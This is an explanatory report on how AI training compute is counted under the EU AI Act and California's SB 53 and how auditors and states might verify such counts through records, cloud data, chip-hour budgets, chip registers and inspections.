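# Counting AI training compute and AI actions, and checking the counts

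## What is counted and why

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer runs to train an AI model. The European Union and California both use it to pick out the largest models for extra legal duties. Other counts track how many people use a model after its release, how much text it processes, and how many actions it takes through other software. Developers can get all these figures from their own records, but regulators, customers and foreign governments mostly cannot. Researchers have therefore been working out how outsiders might check the figures, using evidence such as chip inventories, electricity meters, repeated calculations and usage logs.

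### The basic terms

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Large models have billions of parameters, often hundreds of billions. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often parts of words. A long word may take three or four tokens, and developers differ in how they split text.

Training sets the parameters. In the first and usually largest stage, pre-training, the developer's software has the model predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text, measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Post-training follows. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the software shifts the parameters to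 make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Inference means running a model to produce outputs without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question. It is harder to separate from training than it used to be, because reinforcement learning requires many attempts and producing each attempt is itself inference. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Anyone writing a rule on training compute has to decide how much of this work counts.

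This report measures training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP here always means a total number of operations. Chip makers use a similar term, FLOPS, for operations per second.

Developers do this arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips at a time. Each chip has a theoretical peak speed that real work never reaches, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. Suppose a chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of it. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, whether or not it is working. At 30 per cent utilisation the same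 run would take 39 days, so an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates still has to estimate utilisation to calculate the total FLOP.

For deployed systems, the useful units are tokens, tool calls and actions. A tool call is a model's request to outside software, such as a request to run code or send a message. An action is a step that changes something outside the system. One tool call may involve no actions (looking up a train time), one (sending an email) or thousands (running a script that deletes thousands of files).

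### From a reading to a risk

Training compute is a proxy that people count because they cannot directly measure what concerns them. Erben and colleagues give four practical reasons for using it. More compute has so far been associated with more capable models. A developer can estimate the figure while planning a run, before there is any model to test. An outsider can check hardware use without seeing proprietary details of the model. The figure also follows cost, so a rule based on it falls on the developers with the most money. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that large training runs need big clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Many properties of models are hard to verify directly, even for their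 developers.

Estimating risk from evidence takes several inferences. In a data centre, the operator runs the chips and makes claims about them, and the verifier checks those claims without having to trust the operator. The verifier starts with evidence such as a power meter reading or an inventory of chips, and infers the number of operations. From that number the verifier infers roughly how capable the resulting model is, and from the capability, how much harm the model might do. For a deployed system, the verifier starts with a log file and infers the number of tool calls, then the amount of activity in the world, then the harm.

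Any one of these steps can go wrong while the others hold:

- An inventory of chips may be right to the last unit and the count of operations still a third too high, because the verifier assumed 40 per cent utilisation and the true figure was 30.
- The count may be exact and the estimate of capability wrong. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations, so a model at 10^25 FLOP today will tend to be more capable than one that took 10^25 FLOP some years ago.
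- The estimate of capability may be right and the estimate of risk wrong. As Erben and colleagues note, a capability that is dangerous when new can become less so as society builds defences, some of them with AI.

In deployment, a log may record the correct number of tool calls but still give a wrong idea of how many actions the AI took. A single bad action may also do more damage than a million routine ones.

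How accurate a verifier's count must be therefore depends on how it will be used. A regulator who only wants to know whether a model passed 10^25 FLOP needs nothing beyond the count, and the accuracy required depends on how close the model is to that threshold. If a developer declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the model is below the threshold even if the true figure is twice as high. If the developer declares 9 × 10^24, a true figure 15 per cent higher would put the model over it. A government that wants to know whether the model is dangerous gains little from a more accurate count if compute is a poor guide to capability, and Erben and colleagues already describe the correlation between pre-training compute and capability as weaker than it was.

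### Correct figures and complete figures

When an operator declares a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the verifier has to check that the figure is right and that the operator did not leave out another, larger run. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems with mostly separate tools. To test a declared amount, they suggest comparing an estimate based on the chips and running time with one based on the size of the model and its training data, or asking the cloud company that rented out the chips for its records. To find undeclared runs, they suggest having cloud companies identify their large customers much as banks do, keeping a regulatory register of big clusters, and looking for models that perform too well for their declared compute. They also want protection for employees who report violations.

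Completeness is the harder of the two to establish. A verifier checking a declared figure has a document to test line by line, but one searching for undeclared work needs a list of every place where it could have happened, and the assurance depends on how complete that list is. Developers can rent capacity in another country, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. They can also train on chips that they have declared as busy with inference. If a site had 100,000 of the chips from the earlier example, diverting 5,000 of them would be enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days, so a verifier who had accounted for 95 per cent of the site's capacity could not rule out such a run.

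The same gap exists for deployed systems. A provider's log may record each tool call correctly but omit a whole product or copies of the model that run on other people's machines.

### Honest error and gaming

Even a truthful operator will get the number somewhat wrong. Engineers forget to count a failed run, sensors drift, and two teams apply different rules about which operations to include. Erben and colleagues observe that there is no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model, so honest developers will produce figures that are not fully comparable. These errors either vary in both directions or are biased in one direction by a fairly steady amount. A verifier can measure that bias on workloads of known size and correct for it.

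An operator who games a count chooses the size and direction of the error. A developer slightly above a threshold needs to lower its count only enough to fall below it, and will look for a weakness in the method that allows this. A method's accuracy with cooperative operators is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy with this developer. An operator can also game a count without lying. Erben and colleagues warn that each legal definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the rule's purpose. For example, if a rule ignored the compute used to generate artificial training data, a developer could shift work there and truthfully declare a lower total.

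A verifier can use the incentives of whoever reports a count to work out in advance which errors to look for. A developer under a threshold rule gains by reporting less, so the verifier needs evidence that the total was no higher than the declared figure (a ceiling). A company that sells access to a model by the token gains by reporting more, so its customer needs evidence that the model processed at least as many tokens as the bill states (a floor). Evidence that serves one purpose may be useless for the other. Repeating a sample of the declared computation can support the claim that the operator did that work, but it cannot show on its own that the operator did no other work. An estimate that tends to run high can cause trouble for honest developers under a threshold rule, but it doesn't help dishonest ones hide computation. The same estimate would be useless to a customer checking for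 overbilling.

The same company can also have reasons both to overstate and to understate its counts. An agreement that limited training but not inference would give an operator a reason to overstate its inference, to hide chip-hours used for training. A company may want to report a large number of users to investors and a small one to a regulator, but the regulator can then compare the two figures.

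### The numbers now in law

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) most strictly when they pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so could pose such a risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. European Commission guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, together with the kinds of output a model can generate, to decide whether it counts as general-purpose.

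The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, and some of these concern use. Point (f) presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, and point (g) lists the number of registered end-users but sets no threshold (both quoted in Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*). Wide use raises a different worry from the one behind the compute threshold, because a model need not be especially capable to cause harm this way. A slight political or cultural bias that is trivial in one answer can shift what a society believes when it reaches millions of users. Röttger and colleagues expect such harms to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but think they are almost certainly occurring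 already. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive under point (e), which sets no number of actions.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives it as 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The word "integer" matters because chips can do some AI arithmetic on whole numbers, while the European text refers only to floating-point operations. Most of the Californian duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of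 AI*.

Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a factor of ten is about a year and a half of growth. They recommend that the EU also raise its threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 covers previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, mainly by postponing duties for high-risk systems such as those in recruitment and credit scoring. The rules on general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, still apply as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

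These figures are self-reported. In the EU, providers notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the compute threshold or they expect it to, and they supply their own estimate and the method behind it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes. California's legislators considered independent audits from 2030 but dropped them while narrowing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But an evaluation tests what a model can do, and the finished parameters don't record how many operations produced them,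 so checking the compute figure requires other evidence.

Interest in such evidence grew in 2026 with calls to slow down, or "pace", frontier AI development. Employees of AI companies asked governments to do so in an open letter. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and for third-party evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they include verification technology in their seven areas for action because it would enable agreements between parties that distrust each other (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). Finland and Norway are leading an effort to set up an international monitoring body for AI safety, which 20 more countries have signed and the European Union supports (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI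 Act Newsletter #112*).

Experts disagree about how soon verification between rival states could work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for mechanisms built into the chips ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. It therefore expects any incremental approach to begin with other techniques, such as self-reporting and audit trails that are hard to falsify.

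## Training compute from a developer's own records

A developer can estimate training compute in two standard ways, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Both methods take only a few multiplications, and any large developer already keeps the necessary records because compute is a large expense that it has to account for.

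### Estimating from the model's design

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. The software multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The forward pass, which takes a token from input to prediction, therefore requires about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for that token.

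The software then works back from the error in the prediction (the backward pass). For each parameter it calculates how the error would change if the parameter changed, so that it can adjust the parameter. It also calculates how the error would change if the incoming number changed, because the earlier layers of the model need that result for their own adjustments. Each of these calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs about 4N. Both passes together cost 6N per token, and a run over D tokens costs

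C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute.

Both inputs are easy to get wrong. N is the number of parameters used for each token, which can be far smaller than the model's total. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. If such a model had 600 billion parameters and used 40 billion per token, setting N to 600 billion would overstate the compute fifteen-fold.

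Text counts toward D each time the developer trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Counting the text only once would give less than a hundredth of that compute.

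Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so by the simple formula, training takes about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Erben and colleagues put the total at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The simple formula leaves out the computation the model uses to compare each token with others around it, which grows with the length of the text. Meta trained mostly on examples of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5 per cent of the training used examples of 131,000. A detailed calculation that includes these comparisons gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the simple total is about 6 per cent lower. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend the simple formula in most cases, though a developer that trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed version.

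### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware formula multiplies four figures:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. Each chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format usually used for training, so the cluster could in theory perform 1.4 × 10^24 operations a day. At that rate, it would have completed the run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 27 days. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent of peak as the normal range of utilisation for language models. At 40 per cent, the run would take 68 days, or 27 million chip-hours. It would take 136 days at 20 per cent and 45 days at 60 per cent.

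An auditor who has a record of the chip-hours can reverse the calculation to find the utilisation. A record of 27 million chip-hours would imply 40 per cent, which is plausible. A record of 10 million would imply 107 per cent, which is impossible, so either the chip-hours or the token count would have to be wrong. Someone who knew only the size of the cluster could estimate the compute only within a wide range. State-of-the-art runs usually last two to four months, and in that time 16,384 chips at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation would perform between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations. That whole range is above the European threshold, but only its upper end just reaches the Californian one.

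Utilisation is usually the least reliable input. In another of the European Commission's worked examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. The Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation and got roughly 10^23 FLOP, the threshold for general-purpose models. At 40 per cent, the estimate would have been 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. A chip typically does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so an auditor who used the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit run would double the estimate.

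### How well the two estimates agree

Erben and colleagues used data from the research organisation Epoch AI to compare the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite Sevilla and others, who found that the methods agreed to within a factor of two even when some inputs were guesses.

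These figures measure agreement between two approximations. Nobody had a true count to compare either with, because driver settings, compilers and the chips' instructions all affect how many operations the hardware performs. The 23 developers had also chosen to publish, so the results are weak evidence about a developer with something to hide.

Close to a threshold, a 1.4-fold gap between the two estimates could decide a model's status. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators take the geometric mean (the square root of their product). However, a model could then avoid the extra duties even if one estimate put it over the threshold. For example, with a hardware estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 and a design estimate of 8 × 10^24, the mean would be 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold of 10^25.

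The comparison can also be circular. Developers commonly calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second and the operations that each token should need, given the model's design. If a developer puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the number of chips, their speed and the running time cancel out, and the result is 6ND again. The two estimates will then agree even if the token count is false. For an independent check, the auditor needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' activity logs or results for similar models on the same hardware.

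Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's architecture or dataset size, which are usually more sensitive than utilisation. A company that rents out the chips can also confirm some of the inputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, accepts both methods in its *Issue Brief* but calls the design formula more precise and often preferable.

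The hardware method has practical limits too. It can't cover work on other companies' chips, such as when a developer buys training data generated by a rival's model. Current tools can't measure utilisation separately for two jobs that share a chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, one fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of a log for each chip. The failures hardly affect the total. During Llama 3 training, they occurred about every three hours and cut utilisation by an estimated 1 per cent.

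A bigger difficulty is that chip-hours don't show what the operations were for. This matters because most existing rules leave some operations out. Erben and colleagues concede that only the design method is detailed enough for rules that depend on the technique.

### Which operations count

The rules start from different principles. The European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes the broadest proposal. It would count all the compute the developer uses on the way to the finished system, with a few exemptions, because a narrow rule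 gives developers a reason to move work outside it.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Leave out if reusable | Count | Count unless the data are public |
| Training a teacher model | No rule | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
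| Merged models | Count all parts if trained further together | Count the shared base once and add the rest | Count, except free open models | Count all parts |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Same as any other | Same as any other | No rule | Same as any other |
| Later fine-tuning | Report the best variant every six months | Count | Count, unless it only reduces risk | Count if done by or for the provider |

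California's SB 53 is less specific about what to count. According to Orrick's summary, its definition covers later changes to a model but doesn't list synthetic data, teacher models or discarded experiments. Two Californian developers could therefore interpret it differently and both believe they were complying.

**Experiments.** The argument for leaving discarded experiments out of the count is that nothing from them goes directly into the final model. Erben and colleagues compare them to published research, which also helps later models without adding to their totals. The Commission leaves out compute that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. Casper and colleagues object that this lets a developer omit a substantial part of the project. An auditor would also find this exclusion hard to apply, because an experiment and a real training run look much the same on the chips.

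**Synthetic data.** The rule for counting synthetic data can greatly change a compute total. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the model that produced them. They would leave out the generation of data that other models could reuse, which they regard as closer to an ordinary dataset. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute.

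The Commission follows the recital and also counts rejected samples. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell them apart from other public data. As written, the exemption seems to let a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data before training on them. Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar move with open models and suggest still counting anything the developer itself released openly within, for example, the previous six months.

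**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Casper and colleagues note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, from which DeepSeek partly distilled it. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teachers, but the final text exempts the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues would count the computation a teacher uses to produce its outputs during the student's training, but not the computation used to train the teacher, because nobody can say what share of it went into the student. Excluding the teacher's training has some justification, because a developer with one teacher and ten students would otherwise count the same operations ten times. But the exemption allows a developer to do its largest training run on a model it never releases, and then sell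 a student with a low declared total.

**Merged models.** Erben and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. They would count it as 10^25 FLOP, the figure for the largest component, though they admit that developers could hide compute this way. The Commission would add all ten together, giving 10^26 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum adds components only if the developer has trained them further as a single model, so a chatbot and a separate safety filter would remain two models.

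**Precision.** The Frontier Model Forum, Erben and colleagues and the Commission all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. But for models with one-bit parameters, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. This is inconsistent with their own principle, because they got 0.16 by comparing the energy the operations use, not the number of operations. Using 0.16 would reduce the count for a model with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B from 3.8 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24.

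Developers also often repeat parts of the forward pass to save memory. Repeating all of it would add 2ND, raising the total by a third, from 6ND to 8ND. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission don't count these repeats because they don't improve the model, but Casper and colleagues think that excluding them makes the count easier to game.

**Work after the main run.** The European Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life and counts any later development by the provider as part of the same model, even after release. A model can therefore cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold months after launch, so providers have to keep counting. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For some models, the later work adds little compute. Erben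 and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of pre-training.

Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count doesn't discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against this exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would make developers justify each exemption in a form that an auditor can check.

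### One model under different rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion active parameters on 9 trillion tokens, which takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of the tokens are synthetic. To get them, the developer had a teacher model with 100 billion parameters generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Generation needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this took 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer had earlier trained the teacher on 8 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments that it discarded.

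| Work (in units of 10^24 FLOP) | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Generating synthetic data | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 4.8 |
| Discarded experiments | – | – | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **8.5** | **10.5** | **16.8** |

The model's training compute is below 10^25 under the first rule and above it under the other two, though every record is accurate. The Commission's total would also fall to 8.5 × 10^24 if the developer published the synthetic data, or to 8.7 × 10^24 if the developer counted only the tokens it kept.

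The Commission lets providers use any method that is accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. If the true total is 1.05 × 10^25, an estimate within this margin could be as low as 8.1 × 10^24. Any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 could correspond to a true total over the threshold. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, when the provider doesn't know exactly how the run will go, but it is wide enough to cover most of the differences between the two methods.

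The other proposals tolerate smaller errors. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking minor techniques in detail if these add up to less than 20 per cent.

### What an auditor can do with the records

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the compute, training time and energy used for training, and to give this to the European Commission on request. The Commission says that providers of open models may be exempt from keeping this documentation for the authorities, unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-model provider that claims to have used just under 10^25 FLOP might therefore have no such file for an auditor to inspect.

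The auditor can use the documents to calculate both estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, and would ask for the underlying figures if the estimates didn't fit other information. They assumed that developers would have to report both estimates, but the Commission lets providers choose one, so an auditor who wants the other has to request the inputs. The auditor can also compare these estimates with a third, based on electricity use.

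An auditor can also compare the final record with the developer's plans. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main run starts, and Erben and colleagues list what a developer should know by then: the chips it has allocated, the utilisation in its test runs, and the shortest and longest likely duration. If the final record shows half the planned chip-hours, the auditor can ask what the remaining chips were used for.

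Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report in which the developer would describe each activity's purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. The auditor could then recalculate the total under a different counting rule, and would at least see which operations the developer had decided not to count.

All of these checks fail if the developer falsifies the records consistently. A developer that trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens could appear to be under 10^25 by reporting 4 trillion tokens and 6.8 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. Both formulas would give 9.7 × 10^24, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing documents in this way can't detect fraud.

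Evidence from outside the company makes such a story harder to maintain. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company's bill would show some 27 million chip-hours instead of 6.8 million. Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' use for billing and performance monitoring. They can estimate the most computation a customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation. Some could also judge from the type of cluster or the traffic between chips whether the work looked like a large training run.

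These figures also have weaknesses. A developer can split its work between several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it. Some developers own their chips or belong to the same group as the cloud company, so the bill comes from the party under investigation. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Commission has the legal power to demand cloud data. They suggest that developers could volunteer the data as proof of compliance, though a developer that was not complying would presumably decline.

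Invoices help when the number of operations is unknown. A developer that buys outputs from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but it knows what it paid. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules. Converting money into FLOP is less reliable. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, but the price of computation falls every year, and there is no agreement on whether a model's cost includes salaries and failed experiments.

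Employees may be the best source on deliberate fraud, since the engineers who ran the training know how many tokens it used. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues propose adding secure, anonymous channels for staff at developers and cloud companies. But an auditor can't obtain such reports on demand, and the absence of a complaint is very little evidence that a developer's records are honest.

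Accurate records can still fail to show how one run relates to another. A developer might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP on what it calls a discarded experiment, then start a declared run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP from the resulting parameters. The true total would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the chip-hours for both jobs were correct, the auditor would still have to find out where the second run got its initial parameters.

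A run the developer never declared would not appear in these records, and looking for one requires accounting for every chip the developer controls.

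## Accounting for chips and chip-hours

An hour that a chip spends on a secret training run is an hour it can't spend on anything else. A verifier who knows how many chips an operator has, and what the operator says they were doing, can therefore look for undeclared training by balancing a budget:

chips known to exist × hours = declared training + declared inference + idle time + remainder

Every term is in chip-hours, and the remainder is unexplained time. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the known chips didn't do one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. In their version, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the register, and the data centre argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. They were writing about agreements between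 states, so the party hiding a run might have a government's resources.

### How small the remainder has to be

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation. A million such chips supply 2,160 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the run would use 3.2 per cent of that total. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use 0.32 per cent. To hide the larger run, the operator would have to hide the work of 32,000 chips for the full 90 days, compared with 3,200 for the smaller one.

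That work could be hidden in the other lines of the budget as well as in the unexplained remainder, because each of those lines has its own error. The figures below are invented, but the errors are modest.

| Item | Chip-hours over 90 days (millions) | Possible error (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply from a million chips | 2,160 | 22 (1 per cent) |
| Declared training | 900 | 18 (2 per cent) |
| Declared inference | 800 | 40 (5 per cent) |
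| Idle time | 400 | 20 (5 per cent) |
| **Remainder** | **60** | **100** |

A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP is still possible, even though the remainder of 60 million chip-hours is less than the 69 million such a run would need. If all four errors in the table ran in the operator's favour, the hidden time could reach 160 million chip-hours, enough for two such runs or 23 runs of 10^25 FLOP. A cheating operator's errors would not partly cancel out as honest ones would. To exclude a single run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to account for the whole budget to within 7 million chip-hours, which is less than any of the errors in the table.

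Utilisation gives the operator more room to hide training. Suppose the operator calculates the 900 million chip-hours of declared training from a utilisation of 30 per cent, but its engineers actually achieved 40 per cent. The declared work then took only 675 million chip-hours, and the other 225 million could have gone to three undeclared runs of 10^26 FLOP. The verifier therefore needs to know how fast the declared work could have run on that hardware, as well as how fast the operator says it ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly by researchers at RAND, lists estimating this achievable speed among the unsolved research problems.

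A hidden run may also be more efficient than the verifier assumes. At 60 per cent utilisation, with 8-bit arithmetic at twice the 16-bit speed, 10^26 FLOP would take 23 million chip-hours, or 1.1 per cent of the 90-day supply. The operator can also take longer than 90 days. Over a year, the million chips supply 8.8 billion chip-hours, and the original 69 million would be 0.8 per cent of that.

The task gets harder as fleets grow, because the errors grow with the number of chips while the forbidden run stays the same size. A million chips is no longer a large number for a major power. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad, and that this is a third of the compute China can use for frontier training. That implies a total of about 3.6 million H100 equivalents. A 10^26 FLOP run would occupy about 0.9 per cent of them for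 90 days.

### Counting the chips

The left-hand side of the budget requires a list of chips. Scher and Thiergart would establish it at a starting date, through self-reports backed by inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then track the listed chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow, covert data centres may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training (training one model across several sites) increasingly let many small data centres replace a large one.

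**Sales and customs records.** A register could track each chip by serial number from the factory through sale, export, installation and disposal. Governments already write rules that depend on such records. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed certain export licences only if total shipments of a product to China and Macau stayed at or below 50 per cent of shipments to customers for use in the United States. An exporter can show this from its sales ledger. The ledger records where the company sold each chip, but the chip may have moved since.

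Resale through intermediaries is the obvious way for chips to drop out of the register. US authorities have confirmed a criminal probe of Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips. An eighth of that number would be enough for the 10^26 run above, though the probe doesn't establish how many, if any, went missing. Disposal is a less obvious route. If an operator with a million chips reports 4 per cent of them broken and scrapped in a year, inspectors would want to see the remains of those 40,000 chips.

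**Inspections.** Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say states could start doing this immediately, since it needs no new technology, but the host has to let the inspectors in.

Nobody has to check every chip. If a share f of the items on a list is in violation and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

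1 − (1 − f)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that a single check finds nothing wrong, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n checks find nothing. With f = 1 per cent and n = 300, the chance of detection is about 95 per cent. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For the hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, where f is 3.2 per cent, 92 random checks give the same 95 per cent chance. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors need about 935 checks.

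These are small numbers for a fleet of a million chips, but they depend on some strong assumptions:

- Each check must recognise a violation when it meets one. An inspector looking at a chip sees a chip, and telling what it is computing takes other methods. If a check recognises only half the violations, the inspectors need twice as many.
- The checks must be independent of each other. A hidden run will probably occupy one building. If the operator has 50 sites and inspectors check 300 chips at one of them, chosen at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of being in the right place.
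- The operator must not know in time which chips the inspectors will choose, or it can stop the work.
- The violating chips must be on the list. For chips that nobody registered, f is zero and no number of checks will find them.

The same formula applies to false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted work, 300 checks of an honest operator have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

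**Location attestation.** A chip could also report its position. Servers in known places send it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the servers time the response. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Timing from a server in Singapore could show that a chip was not in Shanghai, but could not easily distinguish Singapore from Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

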